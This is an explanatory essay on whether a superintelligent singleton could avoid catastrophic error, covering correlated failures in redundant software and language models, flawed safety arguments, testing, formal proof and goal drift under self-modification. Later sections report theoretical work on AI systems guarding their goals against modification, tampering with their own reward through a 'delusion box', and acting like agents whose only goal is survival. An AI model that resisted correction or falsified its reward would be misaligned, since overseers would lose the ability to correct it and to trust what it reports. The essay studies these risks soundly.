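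Ron and colleagues still found that voting helped. Across every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures per million inputs was 131, compared with 387 for a single program. Most of that gain came from almost eliminating the effect of one very bad program, which had failed 10,469 times. Their totals imply that about 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. A randomly chosen program would therefore have this shared fault 38 percent of the time, and a majority of a randomly chosen group of three would have it 31 percent of the time, so voting reduced its effect by only about a sixth.

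Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can show that software versions fail independently at the very low failure rates that matter most, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to take it for granted.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Several research groups have measured how similar the errors of today's large language models are. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at cases where two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42 percent,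 compared with 13 percent for random choice.

Models can give the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, and attributes this partly to attractive but wrong options. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, in a set of about 12,000, that all 37 of its models answered incorrectly. Eckhardt and Lee's theory would lead one to expect both tempting options and hard questions, which limit the value of extra models even if the models have nothing else in common.

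The evidence on whether more capable models err more alike is mixed. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when their developers and architectures differed. Accuracy predicted agreement better than a shared developer did on the smaller of their two leaderboards, but a shared developer or architecture mattered more on the larger one.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion using a measure of similarity that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They divided 130 models into five groups by ability and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, and a preliminary analysis suggested that changing the architecture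 might not be enough to make models' mistakes diverse again.

In a study of computer code, by contrast, stronger models shared fewer failures with other models than weaker ones did. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming problems. The weaker models often made the same simple mistakes, such as choosing a method too slow for large inputs, which the strongest models avoided. Still, about two thirds of pairs of faulty solutions failed on the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict, and the overlap was greater on extreme inputs.

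The studies measure different things, which may explain the disagreement. The first two mostly measure whether models choose the same wrong answer, while Nogueira and colleagues measure whether programs fail the same tests. A capable model may avoid crude mistakes that many weak models share but still have the same misconceptions as other capable models. These findings don't prove that capability causes similarity, and newer models have overtaken the ones in both 2025 studies.

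Even if capable models make more similar mistakes, a pair of them may still be safer than a pair of weak ones. Suppose two weak models are each wrong 10 percent of the time and share half their mistakes. They make the same mistake 5 percent of the time. If two capable models are each wrong only 1 percent of the time but share 90 percent of their mistakes, they make the same mistake 0.9 percent of the time. The capable pair is more reliable, but the second model catches only a tenth of the first model's mistakes instead of half. In the beta-factor model, the capable pair has a lower q and a higher β.

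Using several models brings only part of the benefit that independence would. Nogueira and colleagues simulated majority votes and found that voting among three solutions achieved 43 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and voting among five achieved 44 percent. When all three solutions came from the same model, the figure was 27 percent. No pairing of models did better than the best single model, and neither did a 15-model vote on the Colombian law questions.

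### Shared faults in a system that runs everything

The controllers of a singleton could fail together because they share an origin, learned from the same data, install the same updates or communicate with one another. These causes need different remedies.

Copies of one design share all its faults, as the two units on Ariane 5 did. The singleton could design some of its controllers separately, but if it is a single mind, all the designs will come from that mind. The low figure for solutions from a single model suggests that asking one designer for several designs achieves much less than asking several designers. Today rival companies and countries produce separate designs for their own reasons, but a singleton would have them only if it chose to create and keep them.

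Separately designed controllers can still share false beliefs if they learned from the same data. Overlapping training data might explain why models from different companies choose the same wrong answers, although neither of the 2025 studies establishes this. If the scientific record were wrong about some physical process, every controller trained on it might repeat the mistake, and their agreement would look like confirmation. New observations could correct the mistake, unless the first test that would reveal it also caused the catastrophe.

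Simultaneous updates are the easiest cause to remove. A singleton has no competitors to hurry it, so it could install each change in a few controllers and wait years before installing it in more. Staged release would probably have stopped CrowdStrike's faulty rule within minutes, because the crashes were immediate. It works less well against faults that take a long time to appear, such as CrowdStrike's mismatch between 20 and 21 fields, which had gone unnoticed for about five months. The singleton could keep some controllers on an old version permanently, but the old version would have its own faults, and the two groups might choose conflicting actions.

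Communication is harder to give up. Knight and Leveson could forbid their students to discuss the problem, but controllers that run one domain have to exchange information, if only to notice that a copy has failed and replace it. Corrupted data or a persuasive but mistaken argument could spread the same way. If every controller adopts the conclusions of the others, a hundred controllers may provide only one opinion. To reduce this risk, they could form their judgements before seeing anyone else's and wait before acting on new instructions. Distance alone would not help much. A controller at another star would receive a harmful instruction years after it was sent, but a warning would travel no faster, so the controller would still have to wait for the warning to arrive.

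Different designs are most useful when the system can respond to disagreement by stopping. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, which ran two separately written programs to control its wing flaps and slats. If their outputs differed too much, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. Swedish railways also used two programs, and turned the signals red whenever the two disagreed. A singleton considering a dangerous experiment could do something similar, because it can decide not to run the experiment. But if it were controlling the Earth's climate, stopping might be as dangerous as continuing. Even where stopping is safe, this safeguard fails when both designs make the same mistake, because they will not disagree.

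### When extra safeguards cause accidents

Adding copies and checks can also create dangers. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that safety devices make complex systems harder to understand and can themselves cause accidents. One of his examples is the Fermi nuclear reactor near Detroit, where a metal plate added as a safety measure came loose in 1966, blocked the flow of coolant and caused part of the fuel to melt.

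The political scientist Scott Sagan found similar problems in his history of American nuclear weapons, *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In 1968 a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed in Greenland, a few miles from an early-warning radar station. The bomber had been watching the station so that it could report if an attack destroyed it. If the bomber had hit the station, commanders would have lost contact with both at once, which could have looked like the start of an attack.

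Suppose a singleton runs N sites, each with a 1 percent chance per century of failing on its own and a one-in-ten-million chance per century of starting an accident that destroys them all, for example by sending out a corrupted repair instruction. The risk of losing every site in a century is then about 0.01^N + N × 10^-7. This is 1.3 in a million with three sites and 0.41 in a million with four. With five it rises to 0.5 in a million, and every further site increases it. Sandberg and Armstrong's plan of adding copies for ever would then eventually make the system less safe, unless the risk of a shared accident from each copy falls quickly enough as the number of copies grows.

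Perrow and Sagan's examples suggest that adding copies helps only up to some number, which depends on how simple and well understood each addition is. They do not show that redundancy usually does harm. In this calculation, going from one site to four makes the system about 24,000 times safer.

Sagan later described two further ways in which redundancy can backfire among people. Guards may be less careful when they know others are on duty, and organisations may take bigger risks because they believe their safeguards will protect them. Copies of a machine need not become less careful, but a machine could still take bigger risks if it overestimated its safeguards. If a singleton assumed that the three channels in the beta-factor example failed independently, it would put the risk of losing all of them at one in a billion when it was really one in 20,000. It might then approve an experiment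 that it would otherwise have rejected.

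## How far greater intelligence reduces error

A singleton that overrates its safeguards makes an error of judgement, and a superintelligence should make fewer such errors than human engineers. With good enough judgement, it could estimate every shared risk correctly and refuse any experiment that was too dangerous. Much depends on whether intelligence can reduce the chance of a fatal mistake to one in a billion or only to one in a thousand.

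### The case for optimism

Many accidents came from mistakes that a more capable mind would probably have caught, including the number overflow on Ariane 5 and the mismatched field counts at CrowdStrike. A superintelligence could read all of its own code and check every part against every other part each time it made a change.

A superintelligence would have better models of the world and could simulate an action thousands of times before taking it. If the simulations left something uncertain, it could design a small, safe experiment to resolve the uncertainty. It might also know the limits of its knowledge better than people know theirs, because it could record all its predictions and check how often they were wrong.

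A singleton has no competitors to hurry it, so it could also spend a thousand years on one more set of measurements. If it expects to last a billion years, the delay takes up a millionth of that time.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom made this optimism precise with what he called the wise-singleton sustainability threshold. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 8*, a set of capabilities exceeds the threshold if a wise singleton with those capabilities could take over much of the accessible universe. "Wise" means patient and savvy about existential risks, and "singleton" here means internally coordinated and without opponents. Bostrom thinks the threshold is low, and that human intelligence is enough to pass it. A species with too few members or too little technology may die out, but he expects a wise singleton above the threshold to go on gaining capability almost without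 fail. It can do this without being brilliant, by taking small steps that each make the next one easier.

This definition assumes prudence as well as capability. Bostrom shows that a prudent agent needs little capability, but not that a capable agent will be prudent. Humans are a partial counterexample, since on his account they have enough capability and still built arsenals that could ruin them. Being savvy about existential risks also requires knowing which actions are dangerous, because even a patient system won't wait if it is sure it has no reason to.

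### When the estimate itself is wrong

Suppose a singleton calculates that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying its domain. That figure is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains how to account for the chance that the argument is flawed.

Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. The argument is either sound or flawed, and the catastrophe could happen in both cases, so its total probability is the sum of the two:

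P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

The singleton has calculated only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument has no serious flaw, and found it to be 10^-9. The total probability of catastrophe is P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A). If the argument has a 10^-4 chance of containing a serious flaw, the first term stays at about 10^-9. The second term is 10^-4 times the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, and that probability is usually the hardest quantity to estimate.

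| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total chance of catastrophe | Compared with the calculated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10^-5 | about 10,000 times higher |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.01 × 10^-7 | about 100 times higher |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 × 10^-9 | twice as high |

Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the safety argument is flawed, unless the experiment would be extremely safe even if it were. Lowering the calculated risk from one in a billion to one in a trillion would hardly change the total risk.

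A flaw rate of one in 10,000 may be too low for human scientists. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if every paper received the scrutiny given to those in leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, though flaws may be less common in physics.

When the calculated risk of an action is moderate, a flaw in the calculation could as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. When the calculated risk is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. This argument doesn't forbid every action, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. No plausible mechanism connects the pencil to a disaster, so refusing to drop it is just as likely to be fatal, and the two possibilities cancel out. The formula therefore matters most for actions that have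 some conceivable route to catastrophe. Some tiny probabilities are also reliable, such as the odds in a lottery, because people understand the mechanism completely.

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. A theory is general, like Newton's account of gravity. A model applies the theory to a particular case, for example by deciding which planets to include when predicting an asteroid's path. The argument is sound only if the theory and model are adequate and the calculations are correct, so the probability that it is sound, P(A), is the product of the probabilities of these three conditions.

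Greater intelligence should help most with the calculations. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug in about 1 to 2 percent of cases, and a machine that repeats each sum on separate hardware could make these errors extremely rare. But perfect arithmetic raises only one of the three factors in the product to one and leaves the other two unchanged.

The standard example of a bad model is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. The bomb yielded 15 megatons. Its designers had predicted about five to six, according to Brookings, or four to eight, according to Ord and colleagues. The fuel was lithium deuteride, and about 40 percent of the lithium was lithium-6. The designers expected the rest, lithium-7, to contribute almost nothing, but the bomb's fast neutrons caused it to produce more fusion fuel. The physicists had an adequate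 theory of nuclear reactions but left an important reaction out of their model.

Radioactive debris fell over 7,000 square miles, according to the Nuclear Museum, and contaminated people on nearby atolls, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The designers were leading experts in a mature science and knew the stakes were high. The test shows that such errors can survive expert scrutiny, though a single test cannot show how often they occur.

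A superintelligence would probably have avoided the Castle Bravo error. It could have listed every isotope in the bomb and asked what each would do, and a laboratory could have measured how lithium-7 responds to fast neutrons without a test explosion. Greater intelligence would probably have helped less with Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth. From the planet's temperature and the rate at which heat flows through rock, he calculated an age of 20 to 40 million years, less than a hundredth of the true figure. He did not allow for radioactive heating because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. A better physicist with the same data might have doubted the answer, but could hardly have predicted radioactive heating.

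Suppose a superintelligence cut the chance of a flaw to one in a million. If a flaw carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, the extra risk would be 10^-9, which is acceptable if the calculated figure was. But the system would need another argument to justify believing that its flaw rate was really that low. Ord and colleagues point out that no argument can fully allow for its own failure, because doing so would take a further argument at a higher level. Very small calculated probabilities can therefore mislead. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that a physicist discussing colliders once spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind such a figure must be far greater.

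To guard against a flawed argument, Ord and colleagues recommend supporting a safety claim with several independent arguments. If two arguments each have a 10^-4 chance of a flaw, and the flaws are independent, both will be flawed in only one in 100 million cases. But separately written programs often share mistakes, and arguments from a single mind probably would too, because they would tend to rest on the same theories.

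### What testing can establish

A system that cannot fully trust its reasoning might rely on its past performance instead. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) worked out how little past performance can show about a system's reliability in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

Imagine a program that fails at some constant but unknown rate λ, and has run for a time t0 without failing. Consider an observer who began by treating every value of λ as equally plausible. After the failure-free run, the observer should weight each value by e^(−λt0), the chance that a program with that rate would have lasted so long. Averaging the chance of surviving a further time t over these weights gives

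P(no failure for a further time t) = t0 / (t0 + t)

A failure-free record gives even odds of an equally long period without failure, so a thousand years without failure gives even odds of another thousand. For 99 percent confidence, the record has to be 99 times as long as the period ahead. Littlewood and Strigini note that a program needs a billion failure-free hours, about 114,000 years, to have even odds of running for another billion hours without failure.

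A thousand-year record alone cannot justify more confidence, but that doesn't mean the system is likely to fail soon. An observer with other good grounds for confidence may remain confident, though the record adds little. In one example from Littlewood and Strigini, someone who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure, after testing it for only a thousand, must essentially believe in those odds before the test begins.

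Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar result from the requirements for aircraft. If a system may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights, its average time between failures is about ten billion hours. Testing a single unit until it failed would take about 1.1 million years on average, and testing 10,000 units until one failed would take 114 years.

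Removing bugs as they appear does not solve the problem, because testing finds the frequent ones first. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose testers had removed six bugs. They estimated that the testers would have to remove 23 to meet the requirement, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini mention large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

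A singleton could get round much of this arithmetic by using more hardware to test many copies at once. Ten million copies would accumulate ten billion hours in six weeks. A fault that appears once in 5,000 years on one machine would appear about once a year across 5,000 machines. High reliability is also possible in practice. American telephone switches reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

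However, a test predicts performance only if the test cases resemble real use. A singleton could collect realistic cases for routine work such as running power stations. It would have none for an action that nobody has taken, so it would have to simulate the action, and the simulation would rely on the same understanding of physics as the plan. Ten million runs of a simulated Castle Bravo that left out the reactions of lithium-7 would all have given the wrong yield.

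The testers must also be able to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with only one input a day could meet the aircraft standard after about 1.3 years of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. A controller that makes a few momentous decisions might be tested about as quickly, but only if testers knew what it should have decided, which nobody knows for an experiment in untested physics.

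### What proof adds

A formal proof shows mathematically that a design or program has some property. Unlike a test, it covers every possible input, including those that would come up only once in a billion years. Engineers can prove that two processes will never get stuck waiting for each other, or that a program does what its specification requires.

Proofs can contain mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to reduce these greatly, and a superintelligence should be able to reduce them further. They thought it a more fundamental problem that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, and that description may not match the world. A proof that Ariane 5's reference units met their specification would not have saved the rocket, because the specification left out the rocket's trajectory. Structural engineers allow for such mismatches by making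 a bridge stronger than the calculations require. Software has no obvious equivalent, because nobody knows what it means to make a program twice as strong.

In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini knew of no application for which proofs gave practically complete assurance. Engineers have since verified some small programs, including seL4, the core of an operating system, in 2009. The seL4 proof assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked. A singleton could presumably verify much larger programs. It could prove that its planning code follows its specification, which would remove many latent faults. But it could prove an experiment harmless only by assuming that a certain physical theory is true.

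### New powers and new dangers

Better judgement reduces the chance of error in each action, but greater ability makes more dangerous actions possible. A medieval kingdom could exhaust its soil but could not dim the sun. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology* (Nielsen, 2024) argues that deeper understanding of the world leads to technologies with more power both to improve and to damage it.

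The total risk depends on how quickly the number of potentially fatal actions grows and how quickly the chance of error in each one falls. Suppose that a civilisation takes ten such actions a century, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of a fatal error. Its risk is about one in a thousand per century. If it cuts the chance of error per action a hundredfold but takes a thousand times as many actions, its risk rises to about one in a hundred. It would also have the least experience with the new actions, so its judgement may be worst where the stakes are highest.

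Still, a superintelligence's hazard rate will not necessarily rise. New knowledge also brings new defences, and a system may recognise a dangerous technology from theory long before it can build it. A singleton can also leave a technology alone more easily than a divided world could, because no rival will build it first. It might find that well-understood machines already give it nearly everything it wants. Whether it would then stop exploring depends on its goals, which its intelligence does not determine.

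### When the first error is fatal

People recovered from Castle Bravo and knew about lithium-7 from then on, but an uncontainable hazard leaves nobody to learn from it.

This is awkward for fallibilism, the view that any belief may turn out to be false, however strong the evidence for it, and that no method can guarantee the truth. Its best-known modern defender, Karl Popper, held that knowledge grows when people propose bold theories and then try to refute them. No number of successes proves a theory, but one clear failure can refute it. Popper saw this as an advantage for thinking creatures, because their theories can die in their place. An animal that is wrong about a cliff falls off it, but a person can throw a stone over the edge first and correct the mistake. This works only if a test can reveal the danger from a safe distance.

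The physicist David Deutsch built on Popper's view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that the right knowledge can achieve anything the laws of nature allow, but that every solution brings new problems, so no mind ever becomes infallible. He also believes that humans are already universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. On this view, a machine might think faster and remember more, but it would make the same general kind of mistakes as we do. Deutsch thinks that a society that stops creating knowledge will eventually meet a problem it cannot solve, which is an argument against a singleton trying to survive by never changing.

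In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper imagined a Robinson Crusoe who builds laboratories on his island and writes papers that agree with our science. Popper denied that this would be properly scientific, because only Crusoe could check the results or correct the prejudices that came from his peculiar history. A singleton is in much the same position, however great its resources.

A superintelligence could criticise its own plans, for example by setting copies of itself to argue against them. Mathematicians often find holes in their own proofs a week after writing them, and Popper's logic requires that a theory be criticised, but the critic can be its author. Fallibilism also doesn't imply any particular rate of error. Someone who accepts that any belief might be false can still be right 999,999 times in a million, and Popper and Deutsch both reject the idea of giving theories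 a probability of being true. Their argument shows that a superintelligence could make a fatal mistake, but not whether to expect one within a century or within a trillion years.

A self-critical system can also avoid errors without knowing what is wrong with a theory, by noticing that nobody has tested the theory in the conditions the system is about to create. Kelvin could have noticed that he had no direct evidence about the Earth's interior, even though he could not have predicted radioactivity. A singleton that treated every such gap as a reason to wait would avoid many of the errors that fallibilists worry about.

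The reply is weaker when a system, like the Ariane engineers, does not realise that it is in unfamiliar conditions. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether greater intelligence makes a mind reliably better at noticing when its experience no longer applies. That seems likely, but neither side has shown how large the improvement would be.

### Evidence from larger AI models

Today's AI systems offer some evidence about how errors change with ability. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models the same questions many times. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its error is bias. If its answers vary from one attempt to the next, the error is variance. The researchers divided the total as

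error = bias² + variance

and called the share that comes from variance "error-incoherence". At zero, a model's mistakes are perfectly consistent. At one, they are entirely erratic.

One study tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about safety. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but even on the same question, attempts with more reasoning than the median were more incoherent, though about as accurate.

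The effect of size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty and improved fastest on the hardest questions. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues describe the second trend as noisy. They also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. Making these models larger reduced bias much faster than variance, which means they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

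Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even when the variance itself is smaller. For example, if a small model has an error of 30 and variance makes up 40 percent of it, its variance is 12. If a larger model has an error of 10 and variance makes up 60 percent of it, its variance is 6. The larger model is less predictable when it fails, but it is safer overall because its total error is lower.

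Combining the answers of many copies would reduce a singleton's erratic mistakes but not its consistent ones. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. A singleton could use this method while deliberating about a plan, but not on the results of an irreversible action, which it can take only once. Hägele and colleagues make a similar point about any AI that acts in the world, where small deviations accumulate unless corrected. They expect advanced systems to cause something like industrial accidents more often than to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

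That forecast extrapolates far beyond the data. Newer models are more capable than those in the study, and the largest Qwen3 model tested had only 32 billion parameters. Hägele and colleagues did not investigate why longer reasoning makes errors less consistent, so nobody knows whether the pattern would hold under a different design. They also chose tasks whose goals they considered well specified, and they expect bias to dominate where the training goal is wrong. The results are evidence against the assumption that scale alone will remove erratic mistakes. They provide much less evidence about errors of theory, because nearly all the questions had answers that people already knew.

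## Errors in self-modification and the drift of goals

A singleton might destroy its domain through a mistake about physics, but a mistake in rewriting its own code could leave the domain intact and change the system's goals. Storing the goals without copying errors does not remove this danger, because learning and rewriting can work exactly as designed and still shift the goals in a way that nobody intended.

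### Why a system would guard its goals

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all advanced goal-seeking systems would protect their goals from modification. A system judges every action by its current goals, including the action of changing them. A chess machine would play less chess if it rewrote itself to prefer checkers, so the rewrite would be a bad choice by its current goals.

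In a 2008 talk, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro called self-modification especially sensitive because its effects last. Faster code helps a system for the rest of its future, but a subtle change to its goals does harm for just as long. He therefore expected AI systems to study themselves closely before changing anything, and to write out their goals explicitly in case their original programmers had left them implicit in a complicated algorithm.

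Omohundro allowed three exceptions to his claim that AI systems will try to preserve their goals. A system might have an unusual goal that refers to its own stored goals. It might add a desire for revenge to its goals and show this to an opponent as a deterrent, though a singleton would rarely need to. Or, if its goals took up a lot of storage, it might delete parts that it expected never to use. He thought this last case unlikely, but it is worrying for a system that aims to last a million years, because the deleted part could be the one needed for a situation that arises only once in that time.

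A system that wants to keep its goals can still change them by accident if it misunderstands how its own design produces its behaviour, as a person can take a medicine without expecting it to change their personality. Omohundro noted that competitors find and exploit one another's irrationalities, which pushes each of them to fix the faults. He expected a self-improving system to look for its weaknesses even when nobody was exploiting them. A singleton would have no competitors, so it would have to rely on this self-examination alone.

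### What a small risk per generation adds up to

Suppose that each new version of a singleton has a one-in-a-million chance of a corrupted goal that nobody notices, and that each version builds the next. The chance that the goals are still intact after a million generations is

(1 − 10^-6)^1,000,000 ≈ e^-1 ≈ 0.37

After 100,000 generations the figure is about 90 percent, and after ten million it is about 1 in 22,000. A million generations take about 2,700 years if the system updates itself daily, and 100 million years if it does so once a century.

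For a 99 percent chance that the goals stay intact over a million generations, the risk of corruption per generation has to be about one in 100 million. If the risk without checks were one in a million, checks could achieve this by catching 99 of every 100 corruptions and restoring the old version each time. More checks would not remove the risk from corruptions that every check misses, just as more backup copies do not protect against a failure that affects them all.

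### Changing only after a proof

In *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) described a program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is worth making. One part of the program deals with the world, and the other searches for mathematical proofs. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, the resources its actions use, what its designers know about the environment, and the rewards it should maximise. The searcher looks for a rewrite of the machine and a proof that making the rewrite now would lead to higher expected reward than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, the machine makes the change, which may replace any part of it, including the searcher.

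If the machine leaves its code alone, it can keep searching for better rewrites. A proof that a rewrite is better than leaving the code alone therefore also shows that it is better than waiting for a later one. This is why Schmidhuber calls each change globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the machine's resources.

He also noted that the machine must ignore some helpful changes because it cannot prove that they would help. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, and a machine with limited time must also ignore changes whose proofs are too long. These limits make the machine overcautious, which is tolerable in a singleton. False axioms about the hardware or the environment are more dangerous, because the machine could use them to prove that a disastrous rewrite is beneficial, and the rewrite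 might remove the part that could have found the mistake.

### The Löbian obstacle

Relying on proof creates another difficulty when a system tries to build a successor that also relies on proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*.

Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T. The agent cannot check the successor's future actions one by one, because the successor will think of things the agent cannot foresee. It needs a general argument that everything the successor does will be safe, because the successor will do only what T proves safe and whatever T proves is true.

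The middle step is the problem because it requires T to prove, for every statement φ, that if T proves φ then φ is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only when it can already prove φ. If T could prove this for every φ, it could prove every statement, including that 0 equals 1.

Löb's short proof assumes that T proves □φ → φ, where □φ means "T proves φ". Using Gödel's methods, we can construct a statement ψ that T proves equivalent to □ψ → φ.

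1. T can verify that if ψ is provable, then so is □ψ → φ, and so is □ψ. Together these make φ provable, so T proves □ψ → □φ.
2. Combining this with □φ → φ, T proves □ψ → φ.
3. That statement is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ, and can confirm that it has done so, which gives □ψ.
4. From □ψ and □ψ → φ, T proves φ.

A Gödel machine seems to face the same obstacle whenever a rewrite would replace its proof searcher, because it would have to trust proofs it has not yet seen.

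One remedy is to let each generation use a slightly weaker system than the one before. The agent can reason in T plus an axiom that T's theorems are true, and build a successor that uses T alone. That successor then builds one that uses a still weaker system. Designers can make such a chain as long as they like, but it always ends after a finite number of generations. For a singleton that changed itself once a century, a chain of a billion steps might be enough, since it would last 100 billion years.

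Another remedy is to reason with probabilities. The researcher Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that do this. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on his observation to sketch conditions under which a property "tiles", meaning that an agent with the property has no motive to remove it. The agents in the paper choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation they were in. The paper shows that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if its rewards depend only on its behaviour and not on how it thinks.

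The more realistic version of the result, where the agent makes its decisions one at a time, also requires that there be no traps in which its separate decisions fail to coordinate. For example, an agent might earn $10 for pressing a green button twice, $5 for pressing a red one twice, and nothing for a mixture. If it believes that it will press red the other time, it presses red now and gets only $5. Demski and colleagues admit that their proof relies mostly on assuming such traps away, and they look for weaker assumptions. They also assume that every self-modification does exactly what the agent intended. Their results therefore cover whether an agent would want to change itself, but not changes that go wrong.

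Some critics doubt that the obstacle matters in practice. Engineers routinely prove useful facts about programs, although no method can do so for all programs. A system could also approve a successor on strong evidence rather than proof, as people do when they trust their own future judgement, and accept a small risk with each generation.

### Goals that refer to things that do not exist

A goal can lose its meaning even if it is perfectly preserved. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagined a machine that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. The machine then learns quantum theory, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all in its description of the world. It can no longer work out which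 states of the world satisfy its goal. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is a model of what the world contains.

He proposed translating the goal from the old model to the new one by finding a mapping between them that lets each predict the other's behaviour as closely as possible. His example is a robot that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. It believes the corridor has four positions, then discovers that there are five. The method matched the ends of the old corridor to the ends of the new one and divided the new middle position about equally between the two old middle ones. The robot's new goal was to stand at the right-hand end of the longer corridor, which is what most people would expect.

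De Blanc described his method for translating an agent's goals as ad hoc, limited to one class of simple models and too slow for large ones. Its solution also depended on where the search began, and he reported the best of ten runs. A singleton's copies might end up with different goals if each translated them separately, but if they shared one translation, they would all share any mistake in it.

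The corridor is an easy case because the old and new models are nearly alike. After a bigger discovery, there might be several reasonable translations of the old goal and no way to choose between them. Suppose a singleton's goal is to protect persons, and it learns that what its makers called a person is a loose group of processes, some of which also occur in animals or in its own software. Any choice it makes about what counts as a person could look like goal drift to someone who would have chosen differently. It is hard to call that choice a mistake by the singleton's original goals, because they did not specify which of these processes make something a person.

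### Tampering with one's own reward

De Blanc mentions that the problem can be avoided by defining the goal by what the system perceives, since its sensors stay the same when its theories change. He found this unsatisfactory because a system with such a goal may manipulate its own perceptions.

The same year, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, analysed this possibility for idealised agents with unlimited computing power. They gave each agent access to a "delusion box", a program that can alter observations before they reach the agent. An agent that maximises a reward signal will use the box to set the reward to its maximum of 1. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it expects from honest work. Using the box is worth at least P. Ignoring it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box, at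 the latest, when

P > 1 / (2 − r)

If honest work earns an average of 0.5, being two-thirds sure is enough. Agents that sought a particular observation or correct predictions of their observations would use the box too. Of the four kinds that Ring and Orseau considered, only an agent that sought knowledge would avoid using it constantly, because faked observations teach it nothing about the world. That might be an awkward trait in a singleton, because such an agent seeks out whatever it cannot yet predict.

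Requiring an agent to prove that each change to itself is an improvement would not prevent this failure. Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine, which has this requirement, would still use the delusion box to alter its own inputs. If its goal is to maximise a reward signal, tampering with the signal is an improvement, and the machine might well be able to prove this.

A reward-seeking singleton that tampered with its reward could still be dangerous. In Ring and Orseau's model, when the environment can also rewrite the agent's code, the optimal reward-seeking agent behaves, under some simplifying conditions, exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. Such a singleton might keep defending its hardware for millions of years after it stopped running the domain for anyone's benefit.

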